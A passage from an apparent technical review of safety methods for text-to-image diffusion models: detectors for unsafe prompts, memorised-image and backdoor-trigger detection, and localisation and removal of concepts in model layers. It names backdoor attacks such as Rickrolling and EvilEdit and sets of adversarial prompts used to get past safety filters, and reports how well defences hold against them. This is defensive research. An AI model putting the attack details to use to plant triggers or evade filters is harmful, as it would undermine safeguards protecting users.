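Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, found another early signal in the two passes that classifier-free guidance makes at each step. Their method, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), subtracts the internal activations of the pass without the prompt from those of the pass with it, in one middle layer:

D_t = H_t(prompt) − H_t(no prompt)

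Each layer computes many features, called channels, at every image position. For each channel, CSTI computes the mean of D_t over all positions and its root mean square, which measures the size of the difference regardless of sign. If a channel changes by +3 in half the image and −3 in the other half, its mean is 0 but its root mean square is 3. Neither number records where in the image the changes happen. CSTI collects these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15 and passes them to a linear classifier.

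Li and colleagues also tested earlier detectors, with each threshold set so that 5% of ordinary safe prompts raised a false alarm. The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts each method caught, averaged over several sets of nudity and violence prompts:

| Generator | Latent Guard | IGD | Wukong | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 40 | 87 | 87 | 95 |
| SDXL | 42 | 84 | 80 | 95 |
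| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 43 | 76 | 78 | 92 |
| Z-Image | 41 | 80 | 76 | 96 |

Wukong and IGD did about equally well, although only Wukong has an attention stage. CSTI beat both using simple averages that include no attention maps. Attention therefore has no clear advantage over other signals from the same steps for flagging unsafe prompts.

The last two generators are transformers, and Liu and colleagues designed Wukong for U-Nets, so its lower scores on those two may partly reflect its adaptation to transformers. Li and colleagues were also comparing their own method with other methods.

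The CSTI paper counts a prompt as unsafe whether or not it produced an unsafe image, so that failed attempts are stopped too. That is reasonable for an operator who cares about users' intent, but it means that CSTI, too, was tested on recognising unsafe prompts rather than predicting unsafe images. CSTI subtracts a run without a prompt to isolate what the prompt contributes, so it is unsurprising that step 5 alone was enough to catch 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts.

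### Forecasting the picture itself

*FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of forecasting whether an image will be unsafe. It used about 4,000 prompts from a single toxic category, and roughly half of the resulting test images were unsafe, as labelled by people who looked at the finished images. Because safe and unsafe images came from the same kind of prompt, a detector could not succeed by separating toxic prompts from photo captions.

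FlowGuard converts the latent at step 20 of 50 into a rough 128 × 128 pixel picture. It uses a linear formula instead of the usual decoder, and fitting the formula takes only about 100 example images. A filter then removes fine detail, where much of the noise is, and an image classifier examines the result. The researchers trained this classifier on nearly clean pictures first and gradually introduced noisier ones.

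FlowGuard classified 86 to 91% of images correctly on the five generators used in training, and 74 to 89% on four others. FlowGuard missed about a third of the unsafe images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. An ordinary image classifier was useless at this stage because it flagged every rough picture as unsafe.

These scores are lower than those of AEIOU or CSTI, but the task is harder. They also come later in the run. *InGuard* first screens the encoded prompt and adjusts the vectors of risky ones, but it also checks its estimate of the clean latent only about halfway through. Detectors that examine the picture seem to need 40 to 50% of the run. The evidence for those that work at step 5 mostly shows that they can recognise the prompt.

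FlowGuard reports no direct comparison with Wukong or IGD, because neither could be reproduced, so it remains uncertain how much accuracy is lost by forecasting earlier. A fair comparison would run all three at steps 5, 10 and 20 on the same images, labeled by people.

### False alarms when unsafe requests are rare

Most of these tests use roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. A public service probably receives far more harmless requests than unsafe ones, so at the same error rates, a larger share of its alarms would be false.

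Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 would lead to an unsafe image. A detector with IGD's average rates would catch 95% of the unsafe requests, or 950, but it would also flag 16.78% of the 99,000 safe ones, or about 16,600. Only 5.4% of its alarms would be correct, and the service would refuse more than 17 harmless requests for every unsafe image it stopped.

For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag no more than 950 of the 99,000 safe requests, a false-alarm rate of just under 1%. Of the detectors described here, only AEIOU has a reported rate that low, measured on COCO captions without sensitive words. If OpenAI's tools make 4 billion images a week, and nearly all are harmless, a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly stop about 40 million of them each week.

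False alarms are also more common on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Li and colleagues tested 1,600 such prompts on two generators. These are the percentages that each detector wrongly flagged:

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Wukong | 20.4 | 18.2 |
| Latent Guard | 16.4 | 14.2 |
| IGD | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| CSTI | 5.3 | 8.3 |

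Li and colleagues first adapted the trainable detectors with 200 prompts of this kind. Without this step, a detector might do worse. Such errors would mostly affect people with legitimate reasons to approach a forbidden subject, such as medical illustrators or history teachers.

A threshold that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. Li and colleagues set CSTI's threshold on one group of harmless prompts, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 7.5%. On a second group, the version that used only step 5 wrongly flagged 15.9% of prompts. Combining steps 5, 10 and 15 lowered that rate to 4.2%.

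AUC does not reveal this problem because it measures only how well a detector ranks cases. In one of IGD's tests, a smaller classifier had an AUC of 0.965 but classified just 50.15% of the prompts correctly because its threshold was in the wrong place.

An operator could respond to an alarm by finishing the image and checking it with an ordinary image filter, instead of refusing the request. In the example above, the service would check about 17,560 images instead of 100,000, and most of the 16,600 users whose harmless requests raised an alarm would get their pictures. The service would no longer save denoising steps on the flagged runs, and the 50 unsafe images that raised no alarm would still reach users.

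## Forecasting copied training images, hidden triggers and missing objects

Attention maps have worked better for identifying copied training images than unsafe prompts, because a model distributes its attention differently when it reproduces a memorised picture. Researchers have also used cross-attention layers to look for hidden triggers, poor image quality and missing objects.

### Attention while a model copies

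In *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an existing collection of memorised prompts, which make the model reproduce training images, and compared them with 500 ordinary prompts from GPT-4.

The text encoder, CLIP, places a beginning token before the prompt and an end token and padding after it. CLIP processes text from left to right, so the beginning token contains no information from the prompt. The end token and the padding, which Ren and colleagues call summary tokens, can carry the meaning of the whole prompt.

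With ordinary prompts, the beginning token received more than 80% of the attention at every step, and its share grew as the picture took shape. With memorised prompts it received far less, and the attention went to a few particular words and summary tokens instead. Ren and colleagues measured the difference with the entropy formula that Xiao and Legrady applied to the cells of a word's map, but applied it to the tokens:

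E_t = −Σ ā_i log ā_i

where ā_i is the share of attention that token i receives at step t, averaged over layers, heads and image positions.

If the beginning token has a weight of 0.97 and three other tokens have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.97 × 0.030 + 3 × 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.17. Four equal weights would give about 1.39. Late in the run, an ordinary prompt resembles the first case and a memorised prompt is closer to the second, so memorised prompts have higher entropy.

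At step 1 the order is reversed, and memorised prompts have the lower entropy. The model needs only a few tokens from a memorised prompt at that step, while it gathers information from many words of an ordinary one. Later papers sometimes mention only one direction. For example, *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) summarises the finding as lower entropy for memorised prompts, which is true only at the start.

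Ren and colleagues also found that the attention pattern depends on the kind of copy. The model attended more to the summary tokens for prompts that reproduce one specific training image, probably because each such prompt has unique wording. It attended more to the shared words for prompts that share a sentence template and produce variations on the same picture. For all kinds of copy, attention to the summary tokens fell more slowly during the run than for ordinary prompts.

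Third, they found that entropy averaged over all 16 cross-attention layers separates the two sets of prompts best at the end of the run, but entropy in the fourth and fifteenth layers already separates them clearly at step 1.

### Two detectors and a harder test

Ren and colleagues built one detector for the end of the run and one for the beginning. The multi-step detector computes

D = mean of E_t + mean of |E_t^sum − E_1^sum|

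over the last fifth of the steps, where E^sum includes only the summary tokens' terms in the entropy. A high D indicates a copy. The second mean is meant to capture the slower fall in attention to summary tokens, but a slower fall should make it smaller for copies, so it is not obvious why adding it helps.

In a 50-step run, D uses steps 41 to 50, when the picture is almost finished. The first-step detector is a real forecast, since it needs only the entropy of the fourth layer at step 1. The table shows how well both worked, with the share of memorised prompts caught when 3% of ordinary prompts raise a false alarm:

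| Detector | AUC, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Caught | AUC, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | above 0.999 | 99.7% | 0.978 | 88.1% |
| First step, fourth layer | 0.993 | 98.0% | 0.997 | 97.7% |

The first-step detector took 0.12 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4. These scores are less remarkable than they would be for unsafe content, because copying is easier to forecast from the prompt. A memorised prompt often gives nearly the same picture under every seed. All the ordinary prompts also came from one language model, so their style could explain part of the separation between them and the memorised prompts.

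Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, tested attention entropy again with a more varied set of 500 ordinary prompts, taken from COCO captions, users of image generators and GPT-4. They compared it with three other detectors and allowed only 1% false alarms:

| Signal | AUC, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Caught | AUC, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
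| Attention entropy | 0.957 | 43% | 0.848 | 11% |
| Difference between noise predictions with and without the prompt | 0.943 | 34% | 0.914 | 21% |
| Sharpness of the learned probability landscape | 0.990 | 83% | 0.969 | 50% |
| Change in the attention maps of a few heads | 0.984 | 78% | 0.962 | 54% |

The stricter limit on false alarms explains part of the drop in the share caught, but not the lower AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Entropy is clearly a weaker signal than the original scores suggested.

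The last row is the detector by Lian and colleagues themselves. At step 1, they compare each head's attention map in the pass with the prompt, A^c, to its map in the pass without it, A^u:

S = 1 − cosine similarity(A^c, A^u)

They add up the highest scores in two of the early layers. A few heads in those layers change much more than the rest when the prompt is memorised. The entropy formula averages over heads, which hides this, just as it hid the difference between the rodent and the computer mouse.

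Signals from outside the attention layers can do as well or better. In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how far the latent moves at each step. They estimate the normal range from about 50 ordinary generations and treat a move outside it as a sign of copying. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this method detected copying with an AUC above 0.999.

### Changing attention to prevent copies

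These detectors, unlike most detectors of unsafe content, came with evidence that attention affects the generated picture. Ren and colleagues blocked tokens one by one, starting with those that received the least attention, and regenerated each picture with the same seed. Pictures from memorised prompts hardly changed even with 60% of the tokens blocked, while pictures from ordinary prompts changed much sooner. The copies changed quickly once more than 90% of the tokens were blocked. A copy therefore depends on a small number of tokens with high attention.

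Their repair changes the scores that go into the softmax:

s′ = (C·s₁, s₂, …, −∞, …, −∞)

The beginning token's score, s₁, is multiplied by C, and each summary token's score is set to −∞, which makes its weight zero. Suppose the beginning token has a score of 4, an important word 3 and another word 1. Their weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. With C = 1.25, the beginning token's score rises to 5, and the weights become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Both words lose the same proportion of their attention, but the important word loses more in absolute terms.

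With C between 1.1 and 1.25, the average similarity between generated pictures and the training images fell from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3. The repair did not slow generation. Blocking the summary tokens alone, or raising C to 1.25 alone, left some copies. With C = 2, the pictures sometimes no longer resembled a celebrity named in the prompt.

The average conceals a large difference between kinds of copy. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, kept only prompts with a similarity above 0.7 and tested exact copies and template copies separately. Their alternative looks for outliers in each prompt. It records the highest attention each token receives anywhere in the image, and lowers the scores of tokens more than about three standard deviations above the mean. These are the similarities to the training image:

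| Kind of copy | No repair | Repair by Ren and colleagues | Lowering outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.875 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Template, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.776 | 0.602 | 0.530 |
| Template, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.735 | 0.356 | 0.193 |

Zhao and colleagues found that the end token attracts unusually high attention in exact copies. In template copies in Stable Diffusion 2.0, it receives less attention than normal in the early steps, so blocking it probably works poorly there because it removes the wrong token. Template copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4 remain hard to prevent with either method, judged by the common standard that a similarity above 0.5 counts as copying.

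Lian and colleagues ran a control needed to support a causal claim. In each of the first four layers, they weakened either the three heads with the highest scores, the three with the lowest or three random ones. Weakening the highest-scoring heads greatly reduced copying, while weakening random heads had a moderate effect and weakening the lowest-scoring heads had almost none. In this case, the attention maps did help show where to intervene.

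It is less clear how much of this applies to newer models. When Lian and colleagues tried the same 500 memorised prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, only 32 produced images with a similarity above 0.30. That model may copy less, or it may have memorised other images that can't be found with prompts chosen for older models.

### Copies of part of a picture

A model can reproduce a person or a product from a training image and invent the background. Whole-image similarity scores can miss such a copy because the new background lowers them. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to locate the copied part without access to the training data.

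At the last step, the map for the end token is normally dark, with only a few thin edges or scattered points. When the model copies, the map is bright over the copied region. Chen and colleagues average this map over two early layers and use it as a mask, m, for a detector based on the difference between noise predictions with and without the prompt:

score = mean over steps of ‖[ε(z, c) − ε(z)] ∘ m‖ / mean(m)

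The symbol ∘ means that each position's difference is multiplied by the mask's value there, so differences in the invented background count for little. Dividing by the mean of m keeps scores comparable between large and small copied regions.

They tested the detector on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 16 seeds for each memorised and ordinary prompt, and labelled the pictures from memorised prompts by hand. This avoids a flaw in most earlier tests, which count a prompt as memorised even when a particular seed gives a new picture. The table shows the results for partial copies, again with the share caught at 1% false alarms:

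| Noise predictions used | AUC without mask | AUC with mask | Caught without mask | Caught with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.918 | 0.943 | 63% | 73% |
| Steps 1 to 10 | 0.989 | 0.995 | 95% | 99% |
| All 50 steps | 0.990 | 0.996 | 56% | 93% |

The mask comes from the last step, so even the top-row version cannot be computed until denoising is finished. Only the scores without the mask are early forecasts, and they do not use attention. The mask is more useful for showing a reviewer which part of a finished picture to compare with possible sources.

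### Hidden triggers

Some hidden triggers determine the whole picture, whatever else the prompt contains. Others change only one kind of object, so a prompt for a cat in a crowd produces a zebra in the same crowd.

An earlier defence, T2IShield, looks for prompts in which the attention maps of all the words become alike. This happens when a trigger determines the whole picture, because the other words lose their influence. When the trigger changes only one object, such as a cat, the maps look much like those of a normal prompt.

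Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, instead measure how each word affects the object words. Their method, GrainPS, has four steps:

1. A language tool finds the object words, such as "cat", and pairs each with every other word in the prompt.
2. The text encoder processes the pair, such as "beautiful cat", and the object word alone. The cross-attention layers turn both results into keys and values.
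3. GrainPS measures the similarity between the two sets of keys and values and averages it over all layers. It then subtracts the similarity that the language model BERT finds between the same two phrases.
4. A result below −0.29 counts against the added word, and counts double if the two words are next to each other in the prompt. If a word collects enough of these marks, GrainPS flags it as a trigger.

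Subtracting the BERT similarity accounts for phrases that really do change an object's meaning. If "store" and "motorcycle store" have a similarity of 0.5 in the cross-attention layers and 0.6 in BERT, the result is −0.1, which is harmless. If "cat" and "beautiful cat" score 0.4 and 0.9, the result is −0.5, and "beautiful" looks suspicious. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using 1,000 clean captions, so they did not need examples of triggers.

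They tested four published attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with six tampered models for each attack and 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts per model. The scores are F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect:

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Detection, T2IShield | Detection, GrainPS | Finding the trigger word, T2IShield | Finding the trigger word, GrainPS |
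|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Whole picture | 87.7 | 96.7 | 79.1 | 96.7 |
| VillanDiffusion | Whole picture | 73.7 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| Personalization | One kind of object | 20.4 | 88.4 | 9.4 | 87.5 |
| EvilEdit | One kind of object | 36.0 | 86.9 | 0.0 | 83.6 |

On average, GrainPS scored 91.3 for detection, compared with 54.4 for T2IShield and 47.4 for UFID, a defence that adds random phrases to the prompt and checks whether the picture changes. UFID had the highest score on VillanDiffusion, 98.4, but failed almost completely on triggers that change one object.

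GrainPS compares the keys and values in the cross-attention layers, not the attention maps. Keys and values depend only on the text, so GrainPS can run before denoising starts and gives the same result for every seed. This makes it well suited to detecting hidden triggers, which are in the prompt.

False alarms would be a problem in practice. For EvilEdit, the reported precision and recall imply that GrainPS flagged about 17% of clean prompts. If a model has no hidden trigger, every flag is a false alarm. The tests do not include attackers who know how GrainPS works and try to evade it.

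### Hard prompts or bad seeds

*Diffusion Probe* gives a small convolutional network the early attention maps of the prompt's words from ten blocks of the image model, along with the number of the current step. The network learns to predict the score that ImageReward, a model of human preferences, gives to the finished picture. The researchers trained it on 15,000 COCO captions and tested it on 5,000 others, with 25 denoising steps per picture. AUC here measures how well it separates pictures above the median score from those below it:

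| Image model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| FLUX | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

By this measure, the maps contain little useful information at step 1 and a lot by step 5. The step 1 figures are doubtful, though, because the paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.49 between predicted and actual scores for SDXL at that step. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUC a little above 0.7, not 0.53.

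A high AUC could mean that the probe detects hard prompts, bad seeds or both. The researchers took the median over pictures from many prompts and chose test pictures to cover a wide range of quality. A probe with no information about the seed could therefore score well just by using differences between prompts, such as a rusty blender beside a printer being harder to draw than a rose in a vase.

The seed-selection experiment is a better test because the prompt stays the same. The researchers started ten seeds for each prompt, ran the probe at step 5 and finished only the picture with the highest predicted score. Compared with using a random seed, this raised the average ImageReward score from 0.71 to 0.82 with SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 with FLUX. The CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt, rose from 28.3 to 30.1 with SDXL, but only from 31.37 to 31.41 with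 FLUX.

A rough calculation helps to interpret these gains. If quality varies between seeds in a bell curve, the expected gain from choosing among ten is

gain ≈ 1.54 · r · s

where s is the standard deviation of quality among pictures from one prompt and r is the correlation between predicted and actual quality among those pictures. Suppose s is 0.3. The reported gains then imply an r of about 0.24 for SDXL and 0.09 for FLUX, far below the overall correlations of 0.72 and 0.75 at step 5. For r to be 0.75 in FLUX, s would have to be only about 0.035, meaning that the seed made almost no difference to quality.

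The probe therefore seems to detect some bad seeds in SDXL and very few in FLUX, even though its AUC is higher for FLUX. Most of its accuracy probably comes from recognising hard prompts. That is still useful for deciding which prompts to rewrite, since having a language model rewrite only the low-scoring ones gave nearly the same improvement as rewriting all of them.

Choosing among ten seeds took 43 seconds with the probe, compared with 147 seconds for finishing all ten pictures. Generating a single picture without choosing among seeds took about 15 seconds, so a user would wait almost three times as long with the probe for an improvement that is very small in FLUX.

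### Missing objects

*Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (Betti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) forecasts whether each object in a prompt will appear in the picture. Its dataset, InsideGen, contains about 45,000 pictures from 4,100 prompts, with 11 seeds per prompt. When a prompt named four objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew all of them in 27% of pictures and Stable Diffusion 2 in 31%. For 80% of these prompts, at least one of the 11 seeds produced a picture with all four objects.

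Both the seed and the prompt matter. If every prompt had the same 27 to 31% chance of success with each seed, about 97 or 98% of prompts would succeed at least once in 11 attempts. Only 80% did, so some prompts fail much more consistently than others.

Betti and colleagues' detector, HEaD+, pauses partway through generation and decodes the current estimate of the clean latent into a picture, called the predicted final image. By about step 16 of 50, the main objects are usually recognisable in it. For each object, a transformer network then uses this image, the object word's cross-attention map and a CLIP vector for the word to predict whether the object will be missing. If it predicts that any object will be missing, generation restarts with a new seed.

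An automatic object detector labelled the finished pictures. The researchers kept all seeds of a prompt in the same part of the data, so the test prompts were new to the network. At step 5, HEaD+ correctly predicted 50% of the missing objects and 90% of those that would appear. At step 25, it correctly predicted 77% and 93%. Even so, in a simulation, stopping at step 5 reduced time by 38%, compared with 14% at step 25.

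The simulation is too optimistic because it gives the network a separate chance to detect a missing object for every object in the prompt, even if only one is missing. As a result, the simulated network catches 94% of failed pictures from four-object prompts at step 5. If only one of the four objects is missing, the published rates imply that the network would catch about 63%, including cases where it restarts because it wrongly flags an object that is present.

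In a separate test with five objects per prompt, HEaD+ could restart up to five times. The share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures with at least four of the objects rose from 11.7% to 19.5%. Attend-and-Excite, which changes the latent until neglected words receive more attention, reached 28.0%. HEaD+ has the advantage of working with other image models without retraining. With PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, it raised the share from 42.8% to 51.7%.

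Betti and colleagues also trained versions of the network without one of its inputs. This is the most direct evidence of how much attention adds to a forecast. The results are for step 25:

| Inputs | Missing objects caught | Present objects recognised (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Word and attention map | 62.35% | 93.82% |
| Word and predicted final image | 74.84% | 91.21% |
| Predicted final image and attention map | 33.72% | 95.22% |
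| All three | 76.95% | 93.40% |

An attention map paired with the word helps detect missing objects, but pairing the word with the predicted final image catches 12 percentage points more of them. Adding the attention map to the word and predicted image raises the catch rate by only 2.11 points. It also raises the share of present objects correctly recognized (recall) by 2.19 points. This second gain compounds across objects, because one false alarm is enough to abandon a good picture. If errors on different objects are independent, a complete picture with four objects passes the check 69% of the time without attention and 76% with it.

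So at step 25, attention usefully supplements a rough view of the picture but does not replace it. This could be different at step 5, where the predicted final image is much blurrier, but the comparison covers only step 25.

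## Locating the model parts that carry a concept

Attention maps can help predict a missing object or a copied photograph, but they don't show which parts of the network produce the content. To find those parts, researchers restore, replace or switch off components of the model and see how the image changes. If the ability to draw nudity depended on a few components, a developer could remove it by changing only those.

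### Restoring one layer at a time

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing, a method that earlier work had used to find where language models store facts. It compares three runs of Stable Diffusion:

1. **Clean run:** the model draws, for example, a dog in the style of Van Gogh.
2. **Corrupted run:** the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears.
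3. **Restored run:** the prompt stays corrupted, but at every denoising step the researchers copy the activations of one layer from the clean run.

If the style returns, that layer counts as causal. The size of the effect is

effect = |CLIP score of restored picture − CLIP score of corrupted picture|

Both scores measure how well each picture matches the original caption. If the corrupted picture scores 0.18 and the restored one 0.28, the layer has an effect of 0.10. The researchers set the threshold for a causal layer with the help of human raters, then repeated the test for many captions about objects, styles, colours and actions.

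In the U-Net, many layers could restore a concept, and which layers did so depended on the kind of concept. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions. Much of the information was in self-attention layers and convolutional blocks, and Basu and colleagues were surprised by how little the cross-attention layers mattered.

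Copying a late layer's activations can restore a style even if that layer doesn't store it, because the layer works on features that all the earlier layers have built up.

The result was much simpler in the CLIP text encoder, where only the first of 12 blocks mattered, and within it only the self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh". Diff-QuickFix, an editing method built on this finding, changes one weight matrix in that layer so that the model treats the unwanted words like a harmless replacement. It removed concepts about as well as retraining methods did and took less than a second, about a thousandth of the time they need. The same edit in any of the 11 later layers had no useful effect, which is good evidence that the tracing had found the right place.

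The text encoder probably doesn't store Van Gogh's style. It doesn't generate images, so editing it presumably stops the name from triggering the style but leaves the U-Net able to produce it. A prompt that describes the brushwork without naming the painter might still produce the style. Anyone with the model's weights could also restore the original encoder.

### Giving a few layers a different prompt

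Only some models have the single decisive state. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which has two text encoders, or DeepFloyd, which uses T5. If the noise reaches both of SDXL's encoders, restoring a layer in one leaves the other corrupted, which might explain part of the difference. In the U-Nets, only about 5% of SDXL's layers could restore a concept, and no layer in DeepFloyd had a strong effect.

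An alternative, LocoGen, changes the text that some cross-attention layers receive. Most layers get the vectors for "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few neighbouring layers get those for "a painting". If the style disappears from the image, those few layers control it.

LocoGen tries every group of m neighbouring layers and keeps the one that lowers the CLIP score for the original prompt the most. It looks for the smallest m for which the score passes a set threshold. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are 68 groups of three neighbours to test, compared with 54,740 possible sets of three. Testing only neighbouring layers makes the search practical, but it would miss a concept controlled by two distant layers.

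The researchers also tested facts, such as who the president of the United States is. Here the chosen group is the one that makes the picture match the new prompt best. These are the positions where the controlling groups start:

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

The groups contain two or three layers in the Stable Diffusion models and three to five in SDXL. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, made with and without the intervention, and confirmed the expected change in 92.58% of their judgments.

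In DeepFloyd, the location of a concept depended on the prompt. The layers that controlled who appeared as the British monarch started at the sixth, while those for the American president started at the twelfth. A developer who wanted to remove many unsafe concepts from such a model might need to search for each one separately.

Basu and colleagues then edited the weights of the layers they had found. This removed styles and objects from all the models except DeepFloyd. They attribute the failure to DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, because the edit changes only how the model treats the last token of the subject, while T5 also puts relevant information in later tokens. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they narrowed the location further. Switching off 50 to 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the key and value outputs of the controlling layers removed a painter's style, but also somewhat degraded the rest of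 the picture.

Causal tracing found concepts spread over much of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, while LocoGen found that two layers control them. Both results can be right because causal tracing tests whether a layer's activations are enough to restore a concept, while LocoGen tests whether withholding the words from a layer is enough to keep the concept out of the image. The layers that receive the words "Van Gogh" may determine whether the style appears even if other layers do most of the rendering.

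Either test gives stronger causal evidence than a heat map, but a heat map is available for any model with cross-attention as soon as the model runs. A developer has to search for the controlling layers again in each new model design, and the search may fail.

### The layers that control written text

Image models can also write offensive words on a sign or T-shirt, and a filter trained to recognise nudity or blood would not detect them. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that determine which words appear.

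LocoGen is unsuitable for joint attention because each layer receives text vectors that earlier layers have changed. Staniszewski and colleagues therefore run the model on a prompt with the new word and save the keys and values that each layer computes from the text. They then generate a picture from the original prompt, but overwrite one layer's text keys and values with the saved ones. A text-recognition program checks which word the picture contains.

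| Model | Layers that control the word | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 3 of 70 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1 of 22 | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 of 24 | 0.23% |

These layers use little else from the prompt. When the researchers gave DeepFloyd's layer a prompt that changed both the word and the background, the image used the new word but kept the old background. The image's CLIP similarity was 0.72 to the original background description and 0.47 to the new one.

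The percentages count only the parameters of the layers that control which word appears. Drawing the letters must involve much more of the network, since these layers alone don't determine the strokes, the perspective or the sign the word appears on.

In a safety test, 400 prompts asked for pictures containing an offensive word. The researchers replaced it with a harmless one, but only in the controlling layers. They compared this with using the harmless prompt in every layer, with a negative prompt, and with Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers generation away from unsafe concepts. A classifier then rated the toxicity of the text in each picture, from 0 to 1:

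| Model | Controlling layers only | Every layer | Negative prompt | Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.052 | 0.222 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.250 | 0.555 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.407 | 0.571 |

Replacing the word in every layer worked slightly better, but it changed the rest of the picture more. With SDXL, the mean squared difference from the original picture was 79 when every layer received the harmless prompt and 48 when only the controlling layers did. Staniszewski and colleagues argue that this change matters even though the user never sees the original, because the rest of the picture may convey the emotion the user wanted.

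The simpler method may still be good enough for an operator. Both methods rely on another system to recognise the offensive word in the prompt and suggest a replacement, so neither helps if that system misses the word.

### Directions inside attention heads

A layer or a head usually handles many concepts, so switching it off also damages harmless ones. Bae and colleagues looked for smaller units in the path from the value vectors to the image. In each cross-attention head, two weight matrices turn a token's vector into the content the head adds to the image features. Their product is one matrix, W, which stays the same at every denoising step.

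A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits W into simple components:

W = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each component responds to one direction in the text vectors, u_i, and writes one direction into the image features, v_i, with strength σ_i. To find the components tied to a concept, the researchers compare a plain prompt with one that adds the concept, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They average the token vectors of each prompt and compute

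change_i = σ_i (⟨c_concept, u_i⟩ − ⟨c_plain, u_i⟩)

Suppose a component has a strength of 2, and its match with the prompt rises from 0.1 to 0.5 when the style is added. The change is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A component with a strength of 10 whose match rises only from 0.30 to 0.31 has a change of 0.1, so it ranks lower despite being five times as strong.

The researchers rank all components in all heads by the size of this change and set the top ones to zero. For nudity, removing 15 to 20% of the components was enough in their examples, but removing more than 30% could damage the picture. They also tried keeping only the top components. For a painter's style, this gave bare patterns without a scene, but for nudity it gave complete human figures. The components for nudity therefore seem to carry much of what the model needs to draw people.

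They compared the method with others on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using I2P and four sets of adversarial prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced nudity, according to an automatic detector:

| Method | What it changes | Ring-A-Bell | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 97.9 | 25.0 | 68.1 | 69.8 | 50.7 |
| ESD | Weights, by retraining | 76.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 50.2 | 26.1 |
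| UCE | Weights, by a formula | 22.1 | 8.1 | 41.0 | 38.1 | 21.1 |
| RECE | Weights, by a formula | 10.5 | 4.2 | 25.0 | 21.5 | 9.2 |
| SAFREE | The sampling process | 65.3 | 6.3 | 29.9 | 38.5 | 14.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | The sampling process | 19.0 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 11.7 | 7.0 |
| Zeroed components | Value-output matrices | 41.1 | 4.2 | 17.6 | 18.5 | 8.5 |

Zeroing the components beat ESD and SAFREE on every set, but the strong version of Safe Latent Diffusion did better on all of them. With the components zeroed, four in ten Ring-A-Bell attacks still succeeded. That is respectable for a method that needs no training, but a fifth of all components is a lot to zero in a targeted intervention. A control that zeroed a random fifth would show how much of the effect depends on choosing the right components.

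### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that people can recognise. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained such networks on the outputs of two cross-attention blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for objects and one for styles. For the activation vector x at one image position, the network computes

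z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

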